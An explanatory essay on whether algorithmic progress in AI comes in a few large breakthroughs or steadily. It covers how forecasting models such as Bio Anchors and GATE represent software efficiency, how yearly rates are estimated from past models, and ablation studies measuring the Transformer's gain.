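# Lumpy breakthroughs versus steady improvement in models of algorithmic AI progress

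## How forecasting models turn algorithmic progress into a smooth curve

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement in the methods for building and training AI systems, such as network architectures and training procedures, as distinct from growth in hardware or spending. It lets researchers reach the same performance with less computation than they needed a few years earlier. Forecasters trying to predict when AI will match human workers care about algorithmic progress because it is one of the few inputs to AI development that they can try to quantify.

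Most quantitative forecasts of AI progress are composite models. They combine computing power, spending and algorithms into one measure and estimate when it will cross some threshold. In the best-known models, the algorithmic part grows along a smooth curve, by a set percentage each year. Critics object that real progress is lumpy, with most of the gains coming from a few breakthroughs, each worth many times a typical innovation. The usual example is the Transformer, the network architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that underlies today's language models. If the critics are right, a smooth curve misstates both how fast progress will be and how confidently anyone can predict it.

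### Compute, scaling curves and effective compute

Training an AI model means adjusting its internal parameters over a very large body of data. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, and the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Performance improves with training compute in a surprisingly regular way. Plot a model's loss (its average error at predicting data, so lower is better) against compute, and the points lie near a smooth curve over many orders of magnitude. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published the best-known formula in 2022, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, builds one of its forecasts on it:

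L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training data, and E the error that scaling cannot remove. The other constants come from fitting the formula to real training runs. More compute allows a larger N and D, so the loss falls towards E as compute grows. If the vertical axis shows a capability score instead of loss, the scaling curve rises.

Every scaling curve belongs to a particular set of algorithms. Change the algorithms and you get a different curve, which is awkward for a forecaster who wants one line to extrapolate. Composite models get round this with an identity:

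effective compute = physical training compute × software efficiency

Software efficiency is how much capability a unit of training compute produces, relative to a base year. Effective compute is the physical compute developers would have needed for the same result with the base year's algorithms. Tom Davidson's 2023 report on AI takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy gives an example in which one FLOP with 2025 software achieves as much as ten with 2020 software. A laboratory that uses 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 would then have an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2020 terms. If it triples its physical compute over the next year and its algorithms become twice as efficient, its effective compute rises sixfold, to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Because these factors multiply, their logarithmic growth rates add, so forecasters can treat algorithms as another term in a sum, alongside chip prices and budgets.

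The matching unit for a single innovation is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. If a new method matches last year's model with a quarter of the compute, its gain is 4. Five innovations with a gain of 1.5 each, if their gains multiply fully, have the same total effect as one innovation with a gain of about 7.6. The identity gives the same result for both histories, and much of the argument about lumpiness starts from this ambiguity.

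### Shifting the curve, tilting it, or leaving it behind

A compute-equivalent gain is a single number, and whether a single number is enough depends on what the innovation does to the scaling curve. Write the part of the loss that scale can remove as

L − E = k/C^γ

where C is training compute, k is a constant and γ sets how steeply the curve falls. The simplest kind of innovation shifts the curve. It makes every FLOP count as g FLOP, so that gC takes the place of C, and the gain is g whether the training run is tiny or enormous. Such an innovation is scale-invariant, and effective compute describes it perfectly.

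An innovation can also change the curve's steepness, from γ to γ′. Setting the old and new losses equal and solving for compute shows that the gain is then proportional to C^(γ′/γ − 1), so it grows with the compute budget if the new curve is steeper. If the new curve is 10 percent steeper, the gain grows as C^0.1. A method that makes no difference at 10²⁰ FLOP (a gain of 1) then has a gain of about 4 at 10²⁶. Anyone who tested it only on small models would have discarded it. The gain from such a scale-dependent innovation can only be stated for a particular compute budget. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, lists among its limitations that effective compute reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and misses how improvements vary with the scale of computation.

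Some innovations make new things possible. Suppose a task requires a loss below E, the old method's irreducible loss. The old method can't reach that loss with any amount of compute, so the new method's compute-equivalent gain is undefined. A model whose only algorithmic variable is a multiplier on compute can't represent such an innovation. Whether AI has any of these still ahead of it is an open question.

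### The software term in each model

Later forecasting models followed the approach of Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra first estimates how much computation the human brain does. From that, she calculates how much compute it would take to train a comparably powerful neural network with existing methods, and the result is enormous. She then lowers this requirement each year to account for algorithmic progress, and looks for the year in which the largest affordable training run meets it. Scott Alexander explains the method in an early review, *Biological Anchors*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

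Cotra's framework models software progress as a fixed halving time for the compute required for a transformative model. Davidson, who adopted the figure, puts it at about 2.5 years, so the requirement falls by 24 percent every year and by a factor of sixteen in a decade. The halving time covers only steady incremental progress, which Cotra distinguished from the kind of breakthrough that takes a transformative model from "impossible" to "broadly feasible". Her framework also allows for the chance that no amount of compute would be enough with the ideas of 2020.

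Davidson lets the rate of progress vary with research spending. Using what he calls a shaky estimate of past spending, he finds that each doubling of cumulative spending goes with about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. He then forecasts the spending. If it grows at 25 percent a year, efficiency grows at about 31 percent a year and doubles every 2.2 years. In his simulations, AI systems gradually take over research tasks, which adds to the research effort, so the curve bends upwards but stays continuous. Ten years before AI can automate all cognitive work, the median doubling time for software efficiency is 2.9 years, and one year before, it is 0.2 years.

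His framework assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train artificial general intelligence (AGI, by which he means AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional) using the ideas of 2020, and that software progress only reduces that amount. He acknowledges that AGI therefore comes from scaling and improving approaches within the current paradigm, never from discovering a new one. He also lists as limitations that the model assumes capabilities improve continuously with research effort and that it does not represent training data or training environments separately.

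Epoch AI took a simpler line in 2023 with a forecast that extrapolates past trends directly. It starts from a historical rate in computer vision of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.5-fold, and adjusts this for how far vision resembles the systems that matter. It also puts a ceiling on the total gain:

efficiency = ceiling × (1 − e^(−trend/ceiling))

Efficiency follows the exponential trend while that trend is far below the ceiling, and growth fades to zero near the ceiling. Each simulated run randomly draws one growth rate and one ceiling at the start and keeps both to the end. The forecast therefore covers a wide range of slopes, but efficiency changes smoothly in every run, without sudden jumps.

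*GATE* returns to Davidson's approach, but within a full model of the economy. An imaginary planner divides investment between chips, hardware research and software research, and the research spending improves efficiency through the same family of growth equations. The output is a stock of effective compute, which determines how many work tasks AI can automate. An optional add-on introduces uncertainty about how much compute automation will require, so investors in the model can misjudge that amount. The add-on does not model ideas arriving in bursts.

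The newest of these models, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), sets its target without reference to the brain. It extrapolates a benchmark from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which tracks the length of coding task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors guess what task length would let AI replace a laboratory's entire coding staff, and how much effective compute that implies. Their software term depends on coding labour, compute for experiments, and "research taste", or skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. In the model, ideas get harder to find as research continues, an effect they had overlooked in their April 2025 model. Adding these diminishing returns, and lowering their estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, moved the median date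 for a superhuman coder about two years later. A correction in January 2026 made the forecast takeoff slightly slower.

In most of the AI Futures simulations, more than half of the progress towards AGI comes from software. The shape of the software curve therefore matters more here than it did for Cotra, who focused mainly on hardware and spending. The model implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, which Lifland thinks probably makes its dates a bit early.

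### What went wrong with Biological Anchors

Bio Anchors is the only model on this list old enough for its forecast to have visibly missed. Its median date for transformative AI was in the early 2050s, and most forecasters now give much earlier dates. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander examined why the forecast missed, relying on a 2025 report card by John Crox that compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch's later data.

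Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and chip prices but badly underestimated software progress. They assumed that software efficiency would grow 30 percent a year, while Epoch put the figure at 200 percent. They also ignored the lengthening of training runs, a smaller error in the same direction. They expected total effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the median forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

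By rough arithmetic, the software rate alone changes the forecast by more than eight years, although it looks like a technical adjustment. Alexander puts the distance to be covered at about twelve orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.6-fold a year, starting in 2020, would cover that in 21 to 22 years. Correcting only the software rate, from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, reduces the time to about 13 years, and correcting everything reduces it to just under 12. Cotra's own date was later than the first figure implies because she assumed that spending on the largest training runs would grow very slowly after reaching about $200 billion.

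Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had thought about this component the least of the model's four main ones. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and found that the compute needed to match the 2012 one had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate because image classification was a narrow task with a clear score that many researchers could optimise directly. She doubted that progress would come as easily on a transformative system, which nobody could yet train or test.

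That argument was reasonable but led in the wrong direction. Slowing the rate was only part of the problem, though. A 16-month halving time means growth of about 68 percent a year, and using that rate unadjusted in the arithmetic above still gives 18 years. Alexander's explanation is that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the easiest improvements, and hard ones. Matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task by the end of the decade.

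Not everyone accepts that a single wrong parameter explains the error in Cotra's forecast. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader suggested that social pressure may have determined the date in advance, so that if Cotra had used a higher rate of software progress, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded respectable. Alexander replied that she had almost no other studies to choose from and that her remaining inputs were more or less right. The reader reasonably answered that when Cotra shortened her timelines in 2022, she listed about five changes to the model, none of them a plain increase in the software rate, so she clearly could have adjusted other inputs. This disagreement is hard to settle, but it does mean that the account in which one parameter was wrong and everything else was sound is partly a product of hindsight.

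The curve had the wrong slope, but a smooth curve with the right slope would have done rather well, so the episode does not vindicate the critics of smoothness. If anything, the problem was treating the slope as known. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had complained that the model was overconfident because it gave algorithmic efficiency a single fixed value instead of a distribution that could change over time. Cotra's forecast put less than a 10 percent chance on dates as early as today's median.

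### Is smoothness a reasonable assumption?

The best-known criticism of Bio Anchors came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk. As Alexander reports it, Yudkowsky expected some paradigm shift that would make the whole calculation irrelevant and that nobody could fit into a category called "algorithmic progress". He also argued that a model that extrapolates the current paradigm should tend to give dates that are too late, because people look harder for new methods when the existing ones are slow to produce results. If deep learning would not succeed until the 2050s, somebody would probably find something better before then.

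One version of the critique does not depend on paradigms. If software efficiency rose a thousandfold over ten years, it could have doubled every year, or it could have jumped about thirtyfold twice and stayed flat for the other eight years. The average growth rate is the same in both cases, but the forecasts for the next three years differ. A smooth model predicts an eightfold gain, with some uncertainty about the slope. If progress is lumpy, the most likely outcome is no gain, and the next most likely is a gain of about thirtyfold. A forecaster who fits the average gets the long run right but is badly overconfident about any particular shorter period, including the one people are trying to plan for. Running the model thousands of times with different growth rates does not help, because every run produces a smooth curve.

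I think of this second argument as the harder one to answer.

Defenders of the smooth curve have replied mostly to Yudkowsky's version of the criticism. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that most of his critique targets assumptions about how transformative AI will arrive that Cotra's report explicitly does not make. It also argues that her compute estimates are not the same as an all-things-considered estimate of when transformative AI will arrive.

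The main practical reason to model progress as smooth is the lack of data. Cotra had six image classifiers to work from, barely enough to estimate the one number an exponential curve needs, its growth rate. A model with jumps requires estimates of how often they come, how large they are and how much their sizes vary, and with so few points a forecaster would in effect be making those numbers up. Davidson looked at specific arguments for expecting discontinuities and found them unconvincing. GATE's designers wanted a model simple and tractable enough for economists to use.

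The AI Futures Project's best guess is that extrapolating trends has worked better than intuition alone, although its forecasters would only trust a trend to last about as long as it already has. Alexander points out that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky described had occurred by early 2026, and that the scaling laws had mostly held. Models that do extra computation while answering arrived around 2024, but he considers the resulting change in the trend too small to count as such a shift. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and human researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) agree that extrapolation has done reasonably well in neighbouring fields such as computer chips. They add that a method that assumes continuity cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

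The six years since 2020 without a paradigm shift are evidence against such shifts happening every couple of years, but they provide little evidence against rarer ones. If shifts came at random, once every fifteen years on average, a six-year period would contain none about two-thirds of the time.

Forecasters who model progress as a smooth curve don't really believe it will be perfectly smooth. Davidson assigns a roughly 6 percent chance to a substantial discontinuity as AI passes through the human range, meaning more than ten years of progress at the previous rate arriving at once. His equations can't produce such a jump, so he adjusts their output by hand, adding about ten percentage points to the chance that AI goes from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them in under a year. Kokotajlo wonders whether to model new paradigms as having some chance each year of changing the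 slope of METR's trend, which would be a lasting change in the growth rate rather than a one-off jump. He leaves the question open, keeps the model's median, and widens his own range of dates in both directions.

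## How a yearly rate is estimated from past models

Cotra estimated a growth rate from six image classifiers, but researchers now have hundreds of language models to work with. Anson Ho, who surveyed their estimates in 2026 for Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter, sorts the methods into "lines on a graph" and "fancy statistics". Both require an estimate of each existing model's training compute, along with its performance score and release date. Companies often keep the compute secret, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so the datasets are smaller than researchers would like.

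### Lines on a graph

To estimate a yearly rate, researchers pick a level of capability and find the first model that reached it. In practice the level has to be a narrow band of scores, because few models score exactly the same. Researchers then add each later model that reached the band with less training compute than any earlier model in it. They plot the logarithm of these models' compute against release date and fit a straight line, whose slope is the rate of software progress. If the lowest compute needed to reach the band falls from 10²⁵ FLOP to 10²⁴ in one year and to 10²³ in the next, software efficiency is growing tenfold a year.

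This method assumes very little about how compute and capability are related, but most lines run through a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain in a month, which compounds to 5¹² (about 240 million) in a year. Anson Ho mentions another line that implies a 30,000-fold gain per year. The estimated rate depends as much on release dates as on the size of the gain. A sixtyfold drop in compute works out to 60x a year if the two models are a year apart, and 2.8x a year if they are four years apart.

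### A scaling law with a date in it

The statistical approach uses all the models at once, including those that set no record. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) applied it to over a hundred image classifiers and found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) then did the same for text, and later work usually starts from its estimate. The researchers gathered more than 400 language models, most from published papers, and had enough information to use 231, dating from 2012 to 2023. Each of the 231 had a measured loss on one of three standard text collections.

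They begin with Hoffmann's scaling law and let every parameter and every piece of training data count for more as the years pass:

L = E + A/(N·e^(g_N(Y − Y₀)))^α + B/(D·e^(g_D(Y − Y₀)))^β

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ a reference year. The growth rates g_N and g_D describe how fast better algorithms increase effective parameters and effective data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so software efficiency grows at g_N + g_D, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(g_N + g_D) years. The regression directly estimates how fast loss falls with publication year, β_year, and with more data, β. Dividing the first by the second gives g_D. With the fitted values of 0.036 and 0.040, effective data grows at a logarithmic rate of 0.9 a year, or about 2.5-fold annually. The matching rate for parameters is only 0.06. Together, the two rates give a compute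 halving time of just under nine months.

Ho and colleagues report a median of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3. Only the total is at all firm. Neither growth rate is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own, because raising one and lowering the other fits the data about equally well. They tried around 90 versions of their statistical model and tested how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version explained about 91 percent of the variation. Versions in which the exponents changed over time did nearly as well, so the data can barely distinguish innovations that shift the scaling curve from innovations that tilt it.

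Ho and colleagues' estimates, extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, imply that algorithms improved performance by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. This number is widely quoted but very uncertain. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every 14.3 months, the gain over nine years is about 190-fold, but if it halves every 4.5 months, the gain is about 17-million-fold. They point out that they do not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. Experimenters have since tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain one innovation at a time.

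A check using lines drawn on a graph gave different rates depending on the performance level chosen. The compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, halved every 5.9 months, while the compute needed to match Megatron-LM, also from 2019, halved every 14.9 months.

To isolate the Transformer's effect, they let every Transformer's loss be lower than the formula predicts by the same proportion, which they estimated at 4.6 percent. Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, matching that reduction without the Transformer would take 7.2 times as much compute at today's largest training budgets, with a 95 percent interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The central estimate equals nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress, or about 20 percent of all algorithmic gains since 2014 on a logarithmic scale. At the top of the interval, the share is closer to 40 percent. Hernandez and Brown had earlier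 found a larger gain on a translation task, where a Transformer needed 61 times less compute to match a 2014 model.

### Later estimates

The newer estimates are mostly higher, and none of them is precise. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

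C = k ln F + b

where C is the capability score, F the training compute and b the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation Meta trained several sizes with the same recipe, so differences between them should reflect compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

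The estimated rate then depends on k. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20x, and the team could not explain the discrepancy. With confidence intervals included, the range is 1x to 50x. A plain regression of capability on compute and date gave 20x, and direct lines gave rates from 2x to 400x.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, used trend lines through models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability level that an earlier model had already reached. The median line gives 16x a year. An average weighted by how much Scher trusted each line gives about 60x, which means the compute needed halves about every two months. Scher expected 20x for the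 following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 200x.

One commenter on the post agreed that 3x was too low but thought Scher's analysis overstated the true rate, because developers tune later models more heavily to benchmarks and benchmark questions leak into training data over time. The commenter also questioned counting models trained to reason at length before answering. Scher replied that if reasoning training makes models better, it is algorithmic progress, just as the Transformer was.

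| Estimate | Method | Yearly gain | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Scaling law with a date | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability score, k from model families | 6x | 1x to 50x across families |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Regression on compute and date | 20x | 7x to 40x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Lines on a graph | 10x (median) | 2x to 400x across lines |
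| MIRI (Scher), 2025 | Lines on a graph | 16x (median), 60x (weighted mean) | 2x to 200x (80%, around a best guess of 20x) |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement after surveying the literature | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |

Anson Ho led both of the studies that bear his name, and he criticizes them in his survey. There he widens the interval for the 2024 estimate to between 1.5x and 64x a year, based on a recalculation with updated data. His best guess is 10x, though he suggests it could easily change. That figure covers all training, including the later stages that turn a raw language model into a useful product.

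The table doesn't show that progress has accelerated, because its estimates cover different stages of training. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict text, while Scher's data also include gains from later training. Anson Ho thinks progress may have sped up in recent years but isn't sure. He finds his own estimate of 10x a year hard to picture, because it implies a millionfold gain over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a broadly similar design. He suspects that much of this gain came from better training data and a few innovations whose benefits grow with compute.

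### How a step becomes a slope

Even if software efficiency is flat for years, jumps once, and is flat again, an analyst who fits a straight line to it still gets a slope, and the size of that slope is easy to calculate.

Let y be the logarithm of software efficiency at time t, observed in models spread evenly over T years. Suppose y jumps from 0 to J at time pT, where p is between 0 and 1. The least-squares slope is the covariance of t and y divided by the variance of t.

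- The mean of t is T/2 and its variance is T²/12.
- The mean of y is J(1 − p), because a fraction 1 − p of the models come after the jump.
- The mean of t × y is JT(1 − p²)/2, because only those later models contribute.
- The covariance is therefore JT(1 − p²)/2 − (T/2) × J(1 − p), which simplifies to JTp(1 − p)/2.

Dividing by T²/12 gives

slope = 6p(1 − p)J/T

Suppose the data run from 2012 to 2023 and contain a single sixtyfold jump in 2017, about the size Hernandez and Brown measured for the Transformer. Then J = ln 60 = 4.09, T = 11 and p = 5/11. The slope is 0.554, which an analyst would report as progress of about 1.74x a year, although ten of the eleven years in this hypothetical history had no progress. The line also overstates the total gain, since 1.74x a year compounds to about 440x over the window, when the true gain was 60x. The fitted rate also depends on when the jump occurs.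 If the same jump had come in 2013, near the edge of the data, the rate would have been 1.2x a year.

Real histories presumably mix jumps with steady growth, in which case their slopes add. By the formula, a 7.2x jump in 2017, the central estimate of the Transformer's gain, adds 0.27 to the fitted slope. An 8.4-month halving time is a slope of 0.99, so about a quarter of the measured rate would come from one invention, and the underlying rate would be 2.1x a year instead of the fitted 2.7x. With a gain of 45.7x, the top of the interval, the underlying rate would be 1.6x. This is only an illustration, because the actual regression also includes model and dataset size, which can account for part of a jump, and the real models aren't evenly spaced. But a forecaster who extrapolates the full 2.7x implicitly assumes that inventions like the Transformer will keep arriving at the historical rate.

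Good data would distinguish a single jump from steady improvement. If a straight line is fitted to data with one jump, the residuals (the gaps between the data and the line) fall before the jump, rise sharply at it, and then fall again. In the sixtyfold example, models just before 2017 lie a factor of about 7 below the line, and models just after 2017 lie a factor of about 8.5 above it.

The usual measures of fit, however, don't help distinguish a sudden jump from steady improvement. A straight line explains 3p(1 − p) of the variance in a pure step, where p is the fraction of the period before the step. Here that is 74 percent. If the gain comes instead in two equal jumps, a third and two thirds of the way through the period, the share rises to 89 percent. The typical distance between the sixtyfold step and its fitted line is a factor of 2.8, which is easy to miss when the models come from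 different laboratories with different data and test procedures.

Sparse early data add to the problem, since Ho and colleagues had few models from before 2017. New methods also spread gradually. The dataset contains 103 Transformers and 127 models of other kinds, and because researchers kept publishing the older designs after 2017, a sudden improvement in the best method appears as a gradual change in the mix of models. When Ho and colleagues excluded the Transformers, the central estimate of the halving time hardly changed, at 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, which rules out very little.

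They also tested for a break by letting the growth rate differ before and after a cutoff year. Progress was faster after every cutoff from 2016 to 2020, but the difference was pronounced for 2017 and marginal for the other years, and they warn that the test has little statistical power. The test also measures only changes in the growth rate. A one-time jump in level would leave the rate the same on both sides of the cutoff, so even a much larger dataset might show no break despite containing a jump as large as the Transformer's.

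The later capability scores allow a more flexible search that estimates the date of the break from the data. Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, when capability growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This 1.95-fold acceleration was just short of the twofold threshold they had set. In simulated histories with no acceleration, the procedure falsely detected one 38 percent of the time on average. The score also combines the effects of compute and software, so even a real break may not reflect algorithmic progress.

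### Do better laboratories use more compute?

A statistical fit can also get the average wrong for reasons unrelated to lumpiness. The 2024 equation gives every model published on the same date the same software efficiency. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that some laboratories have better algorithms than others, and that laboratories decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. Algorithm quality is then correlated with the size of the training run, and the regression can't separate their effects.

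If the better laboratories also train on more data, their models do well for both reasons, but the regression attributes the whole gain to data because only data is observed. The estimated return to data, β, is then too high, which makes the estimated rate of progress, β_year/β, too low. The estimated rate is too high only if better algorithms go with smaller training runs. Whitfill suggests this could happen because a company that can already beat its rivals with a modest run has no reason to pay for a huge one.

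Whitfill proves this sign rule under mild assumptions, then simulates it using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study. When true progress is set at 45 percent a year, the estimate is 16.5 percent if algorithm quality and dataset size have a correlation of 0.5, and 93 percent if the correlation is −0.5. The exact figures depend on a guess about how much the simulated laboratories differ.

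There is some evidence for the second direction. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put β at about 0.37, whereas the 2024 regression found 0.04. Using the experimental value divides the growth rate by about nine, so effective data grows by around 10 percent a year instead of 2.5-fold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values could differ for many reasons. The 2024 study's explanation is that most of its models were of a size at which steep and shallow scaling laws look similar.

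Anson Ho concedes that the objection is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his work, but he still thinks the evidence supports gains of several times a year, because different methods and simple comparisons both find them. For instance, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. He converts that difference into a rate of 2x to 5x a year. This comparison is reassuring because it needs no regression across laboratories. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence, since all of them rely on compute budgets that laboratories chose themselves.

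The 2025 study avoids part of the problem by measuring the return to compute within Llama generations, where the recipe is the same. Its results are weak evidence that the bias is real. If better algorithms went with smaller runs, the return to compute would look too low and the yearly rate too high. The regression that pooled all the laboratories gave 20x a year, which implies a k of about 0.12, compared with an average of 0.168 within the families. But k for Llama 3.1 alone is also 0.12. Whitfill would prefer to run experiments in which the researcher decides how much compute each algorithm gets, instead of relying on the laboratories' choices.

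## What experiments say about the size of single innovations

The controlled experiments that Whitfill prefers are the most direct way to measure a single innovation. The researcher trains two models that differ in one respect and calculates the compute-equivalent gain from the compute each needs to reach the same performance. If a few innovations have huge gains and the rest have gains close to 1, the critics of smooth curves are right about past progress, even if future progress is smooth. A gain of ten is a sensible threshold for a breakthrough because it represents more than two years of progress at the average rate Ho and colleagues estimated for language models.

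### Replacing one part at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They began with ablations on a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards. In each test they replaced one modern component with an older one and adjusted the learning rate (the size of each training step) to keep the comparison fair. They then measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, chosen because it was the lowest that every version could reach.

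| Modern component | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05x |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalisation | 1.09x |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17x |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44x |
| Adam-type optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67x |
| Normalising before each layer | Normalising after it | 1.87x |

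Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, position encoding represents the order of the words, and the optimiser turns errors into parameter changes. None of these gains reaches 2x. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, are hard to test at this size, so the team took a figure of about 2x from other papers. They also noticed that papers introducing an innovation report much larger gains than later papers that test it alongside others.

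Even these modest gains don't multiply as composite models assume. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer with four of the components reverted at once. Multiplying the individual gains predicts that the modern version is 3.55 times as efficient, but in the experiment it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the kind of recurrent network that Transformers replaced. The measured gain was again smaller than the product of the individual gains, at 7.9x rather than 21.7x.

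Their explanation is that parts work best with parts of the same generation. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so anyone who swapped only the engine to measure progress would overestimate how much engines have improved. For the same reason, a forecaster who adds up the gains claimed for dozens of small innovations will overestimate their total.

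### The Transformer at larger scales

An LSTM reads text one word or word fragment at a time and carries forward a running summary, whereas a Transformer can compare all the words in a passage with one another directly. To find out how the difference between them changes with scale, the team trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to about 20 million on the same web text. They then fitted a curve to the best runs of each type from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards:

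- Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2/C^0.093
- LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7/C^0.067

The Transformer's curve is steeper, so by the algebra for scale-dependent innovations, its gain grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The runs show the start of this growth, with the gain rising from 7.9x at a loss of 5.3, which a Transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, to 26x at a loss of 4.4, which takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, so the smaller innovations appear to be roughly scale-invariant.

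Extending the curves to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360x since the LSTM. This is about half the 6,930x first published, which still appears in the conference listing of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The total is the product of 352x from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7x from a correction known as Chinchilla scaling, and about 2.6x from everything else. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer accounts for 72 percent of the gain. Without it, eleven years of innovation produced a gain of less than 10x, or about 1.2x a year.

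This calculation uses 2023 training budgets of about 10²² FLOP, taken from a trend across many notable models. GPT-3 had already used roughly thirty times as much in 2020. If the fitted curves hold, the Transformer's gain is even larger in the largest training runs.

### The Chinchilla correction

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute (C) to make the model bigger, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and data as C^0.27. A developer following this advice with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text.

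Kaplan's team gave the wrong advice about how to divide compute between parameters and data. They had worked with small models, left some of the parameters out of the count, and used a fixed warm-up period at the start of training, which distorted the results. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow about equally, so a model trained with ten times the compute should use roughly three times as much of each. The correction is named after Chinchilla, the model they used to demonstrate it.

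Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain without training new models. They assumed Hoffmann's scaling formula was correct and worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan. By their calculation, the gain is only 1.1x at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but about 3.4x at 10²² and 7x at 10²³. The correction is below the tenfold threshold at those budgets but still larger than any gain in the ablations.

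This gain came from correcting a mistake, so it is an odd basis for extrapolation. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that nobody caught the error sooner because it hardly mattered until training runs became huge, and because finding it meant paying for many large runs. Current practice may contain similar mistakes that are still too expensive to look for.

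### How far to trust the 352x

The weakest point is the length of the extrapolation, which Anson Ho calls heroic in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. In the first version of the study, the Transformer runs stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the LSTM runs below 10¹⁷, so the estimate extended the curves by about five orders of magnitude. The latest revision includes larger LSTMs, but the extrapolation is still very long. Over that distance, small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimate. When the team held the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed and changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x.

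At the low end, a total gain of 485x implies about 50x for the Transformer if the other gains stay the same, which is still well above the threshold. The conclusion that one innovation dominates is therefore much more robust than the figure of 352x.

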